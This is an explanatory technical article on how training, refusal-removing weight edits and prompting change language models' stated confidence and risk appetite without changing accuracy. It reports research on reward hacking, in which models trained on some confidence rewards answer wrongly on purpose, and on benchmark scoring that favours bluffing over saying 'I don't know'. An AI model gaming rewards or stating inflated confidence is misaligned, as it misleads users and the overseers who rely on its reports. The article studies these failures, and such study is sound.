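# Confidence Without Competence: How Training, Editing and Prompting Shift AI Advisors' Certainty and Appetite for Risk

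## Confidence, accuracy and risk appetite as separate quantities

An AI advisor is a language model, or a system built around one, that forecasts, recommends or decides for someone when the outcome is uncertain. People already use such systems where money is at stake. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, mention negotiating for a client, synthesizing information for lending decisions, and advising households on saving and investing. An advisor's output contains an answer, some indication of how sure the system is, and often an implicit view of how much risk is worth taking. These can change independently. A developer who retrains a model, or a user who rewords a request, may make it sound surer or favor riskier choices without changing how often it is right.

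Every language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Post-training first teaches the model to imitate example answers, then rewards responses that people prefer or that an automatic check finds correct. This simultaneously alters a great many of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

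Model editing also changes weights, but directly and for one narrow purpose, such as correcting a single fact. One such edit, refusal removal (called "abliteration" in the literature), stops a model from declining requests. Activation steering has a similar aim but makes no permanent change. It adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity while the model runs.

Prompting changes only the text given to the model, not its weights. It can, for example, add a role ("you are a cautious financial adviser") or ask for the answer in another format, and the effect ends when that text is removed.

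### Where confidence shows

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defines confidence as a model's estimate that its answer is correct. Researchers cannot observe this estimate directly, so they infer it from the model's output.

One place to look is the output layer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one:

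$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. If a question offers options A and B, the token probability of "A" measures how strongly the model favours A. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* notes that most deployed models do not expose these figures. Much research therefore relies on asking models how confident they are.

A model asked for its confidence will write a number such as 80%, which is its stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) explains that once the model has written "Confidence:", it has a new probability distribution over the possible numbers, separate from the distribution that produced the answer. The two need not agree, and there is evidence that they measure different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) gave models a later chance to commit to an answer or abstain. Stated confidence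 predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities predicted abstention only about as well as they identified correct answers, as one would expect of a signal about evidence.

Words convey confidence less precisely than numbers, because the reader has to decide what probability a phrase such as "almost certainly" or "I think" implies. People do this inconsistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews experiments in which some readers took "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others took it to mean one near fifty percent. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also describes results suggesting that when models express confidence, in words or numbers, they imitate the way people express certainty in the training text.

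The remaining way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. This works on any system and doesn't require the model to report its confidence, but it takes more compute than asking once.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether stated confidence is consistent across formats. They elicited it from five Qwen2.5 models in three ways: as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Before the experiment, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum that would count as agreement. The correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07.

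The models stated a confidence of 90 or above in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. Under the scoring of the answer-or-pass format, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should never pass. The models passed in 27% of those high-confidence cases. They are small (at most seven billion parameters) and old, so this inconsistency may be larger or smaller in current systems.

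*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the choice of measuring procedure can change which channel looks better calibrated, even when the answers are identical. A comparison of a model before and after some change therefore has to use the same channel and question format both times. Otherwise, any difference it finds may come only from the change in measurement.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

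An advisor is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. With finitely many answers nobody can check this at every value of $p$. The usual approximation sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, compares average confidence with the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

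$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$.

ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. An advisor with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has an ECE of 0.30, as does one with 60% confidence and 90% accuracy. A rise in ECE after post-training is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has become overconfident. Showing that requires the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, preferably calculated for each bin, since overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another.

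Even the signed gap can mislead if the number refers to something other than the model's own answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) asked models for the probability of "yes" on questions from a prediction market, an exchange where people bet on events. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave events a probability of about 5%, about 19% of them happened. The gap is negative, which looks like underconfidence, but the model was overconfident that the answer was "no".

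An advisor can also be well calibrated without helping its user tell good answers from bad. If it attaches the same confidence to every answer, and that number happens to equal its overall accuracy, its ECE is zero. Such an advisor lacks discrimination, the tendency to attach higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, which weather forecasters call resolution. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the ordering of the confidences, so adding ten points to every one doesn't change it.

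Accuracy and discrimination together can reasonably be called an advisor's competence. A confidence shift occurs when an advisor's expressed confidence changes after an intervention and no matching change in competence explains it.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one figure. It is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_t$ and the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

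$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and giving 50% to everything earns 0.25. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 are the same prediction if one only counts hits. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.20 and 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.30 and 0.90 if it doesn't.

It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability. Suppose the event has probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The expected score is

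$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term is out of the forecaster's hands. The first is the squared exaggeration, and it vanishes only when $p = q$.

Raw Brier scores depend heavily on the questions, because it is easy to score well when nearly all of them have the same answer. Both Li and colleagues and Nel therefore compare each model with a constant forecast at the base rate $\bar{o}$, the overall frequency of the event. The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the model's score to the constant forecast's, and a negative value means the constant forecast did better.

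### Murphy's decomposition and two advisors who are right equally often

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, let the forecaster use $K$ distinct values $P_1, \dots, P_K$, let $n_k$ be the number of times it gives $P_k$, and let $o_k$ be the number of those occasions on which the event happened. Then $B = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}$, with

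$$\text{REL} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - P_k\right)^2, \quad \text{RES} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - \bar{o}\right)^2, \quad \text{UNC} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Reliability, despite its name, measures error as the squared distance between each forecast probability and the observed frequency of the outcome when that probability was given. Resolution is the spread of those frequencies around the base rate. It measures discrimination, so higher resolution improves the score by lowering it. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes.

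Siegert interprets the reliability term, REL, as the loss from failing to recalibrate. It equals exactly the improvement in the Brier score when every probability is replaced with the frequency that actually followed it. Zhu and Ebert, writing for weather forecasters, conclude that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

Two hypothetical advisors are each right on 60% of questions. One is 60% confident in every answer, and the other is 90% confident. The first has a Brier score of $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$, and the second has a score of $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$. Both have zero resolution because neither varies its confidence, and the uncertainty term is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for both. The difference of 0.09 therefore comes entirely from the reliability term, $(0.9 - 0.6)^2$. The more confident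 advisor knows no less than the other, and lowering its confidence from 90% to 60% on every answer would make their scores identical.

Two further advisors are also right 60% of the time, but this total hides a difference in their confidence. Each is right 80% of the time on the half of the questions it finds easier and 40% of the time on the harder half. One reports confidence of 80% and 40% on the two halves, while the other reports 100% and 60%.

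| Confidence attached to answers | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always 90% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 80% on the easier half, 40% on the harder | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 100% on the easier half, 60% on the harder | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The inflated advisor in the bottom row has the same Brier score as the one that always gives 60%, even though only the inflated advisor separates easy questions from hard ones. If an edit turned the 80/40 advisor into the 100/60 advisor, the only damage would be to reliability, which would worsen by 0.04.

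Here the "event" is the correctness of the model's own answer, so its base rate is the model's accuracy. The uncertainty term therefore depends on the model, whereas Zhu and Ebert treat it as a property of the weather, independent of forecast quality. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the term falls from 0.24 to 0.16 with no change in the model's judgement of itself. A better Brier score after post-training may therefore reflect only more correct answers, and only the separate terms will show whether it does.

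Real data bear out the warning about ECE. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence (the verbal labels, mapped to numbers and recalibrated) with agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, and anyone choosing by that measure would have chosen it. Its resolution was 0.032, half the 0.064 of sampled agreement, and its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.147. The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and stated confidence had stayed close to that average, much as a forecaster might who predicts the usual rainfall every day. (The three terms for stated confidence sum to 0.172 and not 0.171. As Siegert explains, grouping continuous forecasts into bins leaves a small remainder.)

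### Temperature: more confidence, same answer

A single number is enough to change a model's confidence while its answers stay put. Divide every logit by a positive constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them and sharpens the probabilities, while a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. Division by a positive number preserves order, so the top option stays the same. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top option gets 67% at $T = 1$, 87% at $T = 0.5$ and 51% at $T = 2$. On yes-or-no questions, a temperature of about 0.18 turns a probability of 60% into 90%. The two advisors in the worked example could be the same model at two temperature settings.

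Guo and colleagues used this to improve calibration. They tuned $T$ on held-out data for a 110-layer image classifier, and its ECE on a standard image dataset fell from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predictions. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, later proved that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that never changes the top answer, though non-linear adjustments can also preserve it.

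The guarantee covers only a single choice among fixed options. A chatbot's reply may contain hundreds of tokens, and the software usually applies the temperature and draws a token at random at each step, so one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. Mattei and Loureiro construct a toy model with two-token outputs in which raising the temperature, over part of its range, makes the whole output less random. Changing the temperature may also leave stated confidence unchanged. If the software always takes the most probable token, a model that writes "60%" will write "60%" at every temperature, even though its token probabilities change. Rewards in post-training can also disturb calibration, but they do so by changing the weights, with no guarantee that the answers will stay the same.

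### Risk appetite and optimism

An advisor's confidence can be checked against the facts, but its risk appetite cannot, at least not in the same way. Buchanan and Foster observe that when economic goals conflict, no choice is correct in the abstract, and the person who delegates the choice is delegating a preference. An advisor can forecast perfectly and still take more risk than its client would.

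The standard test of risk appetite offers a choice between a sure sum and a lottery. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) uses a lottery that pays 20 tokens (a game currency) with probability one half and otherwise nothing, and varies the sure sum from 5 to 15. The sure sum at which the model is indifferent between the two is its certainty equivalent. The lottery is worth 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent of 10 means the model is risk neutral, a lower one means it is risk averse, and a higher one means it is risk seeking. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines the risk premium as the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, which is the most an agent would give up to avoid the risk.

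Expected utility theory puts this into a formula, which Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, apply to language models. An option that yields $x_j$ with probability $p_j$ has the value

$$U = \sum_j p_j\,u(x_j)$$

where $u$ is the utility of each outcome. If $u$ is a straight line, only the average payoff counts. If it is concave, so that each extra token adds less than the one before, the agent is risk-averse. With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$ the lottery is worth $0.5 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 2.24$, which is the utility of 5 tokens for certain. The certainty equivalent is 5 and so is the risk premium.

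Optimism and risk appetite differ because one concerns the probabilities in the formula and the other concerns the utilities. Suppose an advisor with the square-root utility must choose between a venture that returns 20 or nothing and a sure 6. If it puts the chance of success at 50%, the venture has an expected utility of 2.24, compared with 2.45 for the sure sum, so it declines. If it raises its estimate to 60% on the same evidence, the venture's expected utility rises to 2.68 and it accepts. It would also accept at 50% if its utility became linear, because the venture's expected return of 10 exceeds 6. An observer who saw only the bolder choice could not tell whether the advisor had become more optimistic or less averse to risk. The two changes need different remedies, and scoring the advisor's forecasts against outcomes will eventually reveal excess optimism but may never reveal a change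 in risk appetite.

Lotteries with fixed odds are useful because they leave little room for optimism, provided the model takes the odds at face value. But Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a preference for the sure sum may reflect either a dislike of risk or little use for a larger amount, and their test does not try to separate the two. A utility function may also describe a model's choices poorly. The worst case among the six models Wang and colleagues examined was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The best-fitting function predicted only 60% of its choices, compared with about half for guessing.

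Measured risk appetite also depends on the task, so a figure for it means little unless the task is reported too. Mikaelson and colleagues find that recent models are mostly close to risk-neutral, though Claude Opus 5 is more cautious. Buchanan and Foster find risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, using prompts that described portfolios by average return and volatility and allowed only a single token of reply.

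Optimism also differs from confidence. A model that gives a venture a 95% chance of failure is very confident but not at all optimistic. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that the same method of removing refusals made models from two families more optimistic on the same task but shifted their expressed confidence in opposite directions.

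## Theory: why training can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Pre-training penalises overconfidence. At each position in the training text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Like the Brier score, this log loss is a proper scoring rule. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) observes that base models are typically well calibrated in their token probabilities, and the log loss may be why. The later stages of post-training replace the log loss with a reward, and the usual rewards are not strictly proper scoring rules. Training then no longer keeps confidence in line with accuracy, and some rewards raise confidence.

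### A reward that leaves confidence out

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics or code, an automatic check usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. Its expected reward is

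$$E[R] = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence $q$. A model that writes "60%" gets the same reward as one that gives the same answer and writes "100%", so training corrects neither.

This derivation explains why an error in stated confidence can persist, but not why it should grow. In practice, stated confidence can end up at its maximum. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model was right 63% of the time, and its ECE of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are exactly what a model with that accuracy would get by writing "100%" after every answer.

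The same reward does raise confidence as measured by token probabilities. Imagine many questions that a model cannot tell apart, on which A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. If the model answers A with probability $a$, its expected reward is $0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a$, which is highest at $a = 1$. Always answering A earns 0.60 on average, compared with 0.52 for answering A 60% of the time and B 40%. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. A was already the model's top answer, so the accuracy of its top answer stays at 60%.

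When the objective rewards correctness but not variety, any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward, and nothing in the reward stops the model from putting all its probability on just one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) slightly overstates the general case by claiming that every optimum puts all its probability on a single correct response. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, the model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

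The argument extends to models that could decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and one that always guesses. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none, so the model that always guesses ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues conclude that developers who optimise for these benchmarks select for bluffing, and that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help while the main benchmarks keep their scoring. They base this on an argument about incentives, without an experiment that isolates the effect of benchmarks on training.

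Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from Kalai's group that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right, $p$, exceeds $t$. With $t = 2/3$, a wrong answer loses two points, as in the answer-or-pass format that Ghosh and colleagues used.

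Damani and colleagues go further and put the stated confidence into the reward. They subtract a Brier penalty, so that with $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one,

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The expected penalty is the expected Brier score, which splits into $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Hence

$$E[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term contains $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$, so the expected reward is greatest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The maximum expected reward, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model also earns more by giving the answer most likely to be right.

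### Reward models that score confidence itself

Developers can't automatically check an assistant's responses to most requests, so they collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model then scores the assistant's responses during training. If it gives higher scores to responses that sound confident, training will make the assistant sound more confident.

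In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a better ("chosen") response with a worse ("rejected") one for each prompt. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and appended to each response a random score that was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In some comparisons, the two responses were identical except for the score. They tested ArmoRM, a dedicated reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO, a chat model that was trained directly on preference pairs and whose own probabilities can serve as a reward.

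| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response scores above rejected, no confidence shown | 92% | 75% |
| Chosen response: high-confidence copy scores above low-confidence copy | 97% | 60% |
| Rejected response: high-confidence copy scores above low-confidence copy | 87% | 59% |
| Rejected response with high confidence scores above chosen response with low confidence | 59% | 36% |

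ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy of a good response above the low-confidence copy in 2,884 cases and below it in 89. That preference is defensible for good responses, but ArmoRM also showed it for 87% of the rejected responses, where lower confidence would have been more accurate. The appended confidence number was often enough to reverse ArmoRM's ranking of a good and a bad response. Tulu-2-DPO had a much weaker bias in the same direction.

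Leng and colleagues then tested whether this bias carries over into the assistant. They fine-tuned reward models to score chosen responses higher when they stated high confidence, and rejected responses higher when they stated low confidence. They trained assistants built on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with the corrected and uncorrected reward models, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence. The corrected reward model produced the lower ECE in all 24 comparisons, which covered six datasets and two prompting styles. On the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA, with Llama answering directly, ECE was 0.12 with the corrected reward model and 0.22 with the uncorrected one, while accuracy was nearly the same (77.1% and 77.5%).

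This is good evidence that reward models can cause overconfidence, but the correction was only partial. On the same test the AUROC was still 0.56, so the assistant's confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were right. On grade-school mathematics, answered without written reasoning, Llama was right about 12% of the time and its ECE was still 0.84. The experiment also varied a numerical confidence score rather than phrases such as "I'm certain", and people may react differently to the two.

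### How preference training sharpens probabilities

Preference training could inflate token probabilities even with a perfect reward model. To stop a model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, developers usually add a penalty for leaving the starting model. Training then maximises

$$E_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem:

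$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ cancels in the ratio of any two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies their odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward.

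Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the more likely answer's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of 1.5 by $e^{1/\beta} = e^2 \approx 7.39$, which raises them to about 11.1 and changes the probabilities to about 0.92 and 0.08. The top answer doesn't change, so a system that always gives its top answer is right exactly as often as before, but that answer's token probability has risen by 32 percentage points.

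Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of human choice behind these rewards, a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the first answer. Training has raised the language model's probability of giving that answer from 60% to 92%, well above 73%. Part of the excess comes from the weak penalty for departing from the starting model, since with $\beta = 1$ the result would be 80%. The rest comes from the starting model's existing preference for the first answer. If it had started at 50%, training with $\beta = 1$ would have brought it to the same 73%. Neither the 73% nor the 92% measures how likely the answer is to be true. If people had preferred a wrong answer by the same margin, training would have raised its odds by the same factor.

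Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores a minority preference. If the starting model gives one response a tiny probability relative to another, multiplying that relative probability by a moderate factor still leaves it tiny. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's relative probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more spread out. They suspect that differences in length cause these extreme values, because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by another number below one.

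The answers A to D are all one letter long, so this finding may not apply to multiple-choice exam questions. In their 2025 paper, Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that the collapse still generalises, and that preference-trained models put most of their probability on one option whether or not it is correct. They fine-tuned several such models on questions from the relevant field, which cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. This shows that the damage is reversible, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because fine-tuning on labelled answers brings back the log loss, which should improve calibration whatever had spoiled it.

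The same paper defines a threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model could reach. A model below the threshold can in principle remove its calibration error without losing accuracy, but a model above it must retain some of that error. Preference-trained models are typically below the threshold, but its value depends on what current models can achieve, and nobody can calculate it in advance.

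### How far confidence rewards repair the damage

Damani and colleagues call training with the Brier penalty reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). On HotpotQA, it produced an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the correctness-only reward, while accuracy was about one point lower (62.1% against 63.0%). AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model had learned to distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones and had not just lowered its confidence on every answer.

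The model's calibration improved less outside its training task. Its ECE averaged 0.21 on six other datasets, less than half the correctness-only model's 0.46 but still large. It also gave high confidence to several mutually exclusive answers to the same question, with totals above 100%.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from RLCR's reward rather than its prompt, which instructs the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same instruction, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without any such analysis.

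#### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to a confidence reward can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. If the reward is only the Brier penalty, with no point for correctness, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $-p(1-p)$ when the model reports its confidence honestly. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, that is $-0.24$. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, scores higher, at 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

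Adding the point for correctness prevents deliberate failure only if the penalty is not too heavy. With a weight of $k$ on the Brier penalty, an honest model earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average. At $k = 1$ this is $p^2$, which never falls as $p$ rises. At $k = 2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model does better to fail on purpose at any question it would probably get wrong. The log score, added to the point for correctness, rewards deliberate failure on even more questions, those with $p$ below about 0.65. A proper confidence reward avoids this problem exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence.

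Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model under each scheme. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Best expected reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | $p(2p-1)$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
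| Correctness plus log score | $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relative losses are largest on hard questions, as the derivation predicts. In some cases the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the incentive did not always take effect. Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics set, DeepMath, but barely changed it on another, BigMath, even on hard questions that the model got right only a third of the time.

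Even a reward that is safe from hacking can bias a model's confidence. Tan and colleagues constructed a family of rewards for which honesty is always best, but some penalize overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount, and others do the reverse. Models trained with the first kind were generally more overconfident. The correctness-only reward is the limiting case of the first kind, with no penalty for overstatement.

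#### Why accuracy and calibration can conflict

Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for why adding calibration to the training objective might cost accuracy. Suppose each response carries some confidence $\phi$, and right responses tend to carry more of it than wrong ones. Training that makes right responses more likely will then raise the model's average confidence too. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires that average to fall. They express this as the inner product of the two directions of training:

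$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar\phi}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

Here $R$ is correctness, $\bar\phi$ is average confidence and $\ell$ is the calibration loss. An overconfident model reduces its loss by lowering $\bar\phi$, so the derivative is positive. The covariance is positive by assumption. The product is negative, so a small step towards one goal moves the model away from the other.

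The formula leaves out that higher accuracy also narrows an overconfident model's calibration gap. If the loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy $\bar R$, counting both effects gives $2(\bar\phi - \bar R)[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R,\phi)]$. This can't be negative for an overconfident model, because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its covariance with correctness can't exceed the variance of correctness. The conflict therefore applies to training that treats accuracy as a fixed target at each step, but not to all calibration rewards. It also doesn't contradict the derivation for RLCR, which concerns where training would end rather than the path it takes.

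Their remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), rewards the two goals separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for the tokens before the marker depends on whether the answer is correct. The reward for the tokens after it rises as the stated confidence gets closer to a target, which combines the correctness of that answer with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question.

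On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. RLCR reached a similar ECE, 0.139, but only 56.5% accuracy. The correctness-only model scored 60.4%, but when it also had to state its confidence, it scored 57.4% with an ECE of 0.372. RLCR was about one point less accurate than this confidence-stating version on average, and seven points less accurate on the AIME 2024 competition problems. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. This is their best evidence of interference, though it comes from one model.

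DCPO works better in these tests than its theory suggests. Its proof of calibration assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but its reward is the absolute distance from the target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not proper. Suppose the model is right in 60% of attempts, cannot tell which, and the blend is half and half. The target is then 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. Stating 80% every time minimises the average distance, so an optimal model would overstate its confidence by 20 points.

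### When every sampled answer is certain

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces at least sometimes. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, argue that this rules out calibrated token probabilities in models that reason before they answer. They drew 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, on common-sense questions and on judging whether a text is safe. The final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task, so training had almost no less confident responses to reinforce.

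To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave it a probability close to 1. The reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the final token, so the token's probability reflects only what the reasoning concluded and contains little information about whether that conclusion is true.

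Yaldiz and colleagues then trained the final token separately, towards certainty when the answer was right and towards an even spread over the options when it was wrong. For the largest model, ECE on the common-sense questions fell from 14.8% to 10.6%, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%.

Their claim concerns only the probability of one token, in models of at most eight billion parameters. RLCR shows that reinforcement learning can make stated confidence much better calibrated in a model that starts out badly overconfident. A correctness-only reward also would not favour hesitant responses, even if they were plentiful, because the reward for a right answer is the same at any confidence.

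### Size and direction

None of these derivations gives the size of the change in a particular model. The jump from 60% to 92% follows from an assumed reward gap and an assumed $\beta$, and it describes training run to its end point, whereas developers usually stop earlier. Xiao, Li and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the bias without removing it. The strength of a reward model's bias also has to be measured, since it differs between models such as ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO.

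Theory does not predict whether an edit to a model's weights will raise or lower its confidence. An edit that removes refusals has no reward for confidence and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so there is no optimum to derive. If the edit happens to widen the logit gap between the top two answers by 0.5, a 60% probability becomes 71%, and if it narrows the gap by 0.3, the probability falls to 53%. The top answer stays the same in both cases, and the purpose of the edit does not determine which one occurs. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* found opposite shifts in two model families, which is compatible with this analysis, but nothing derived here would have predicted the direction for each family.

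## Confidence measured before and after post-training

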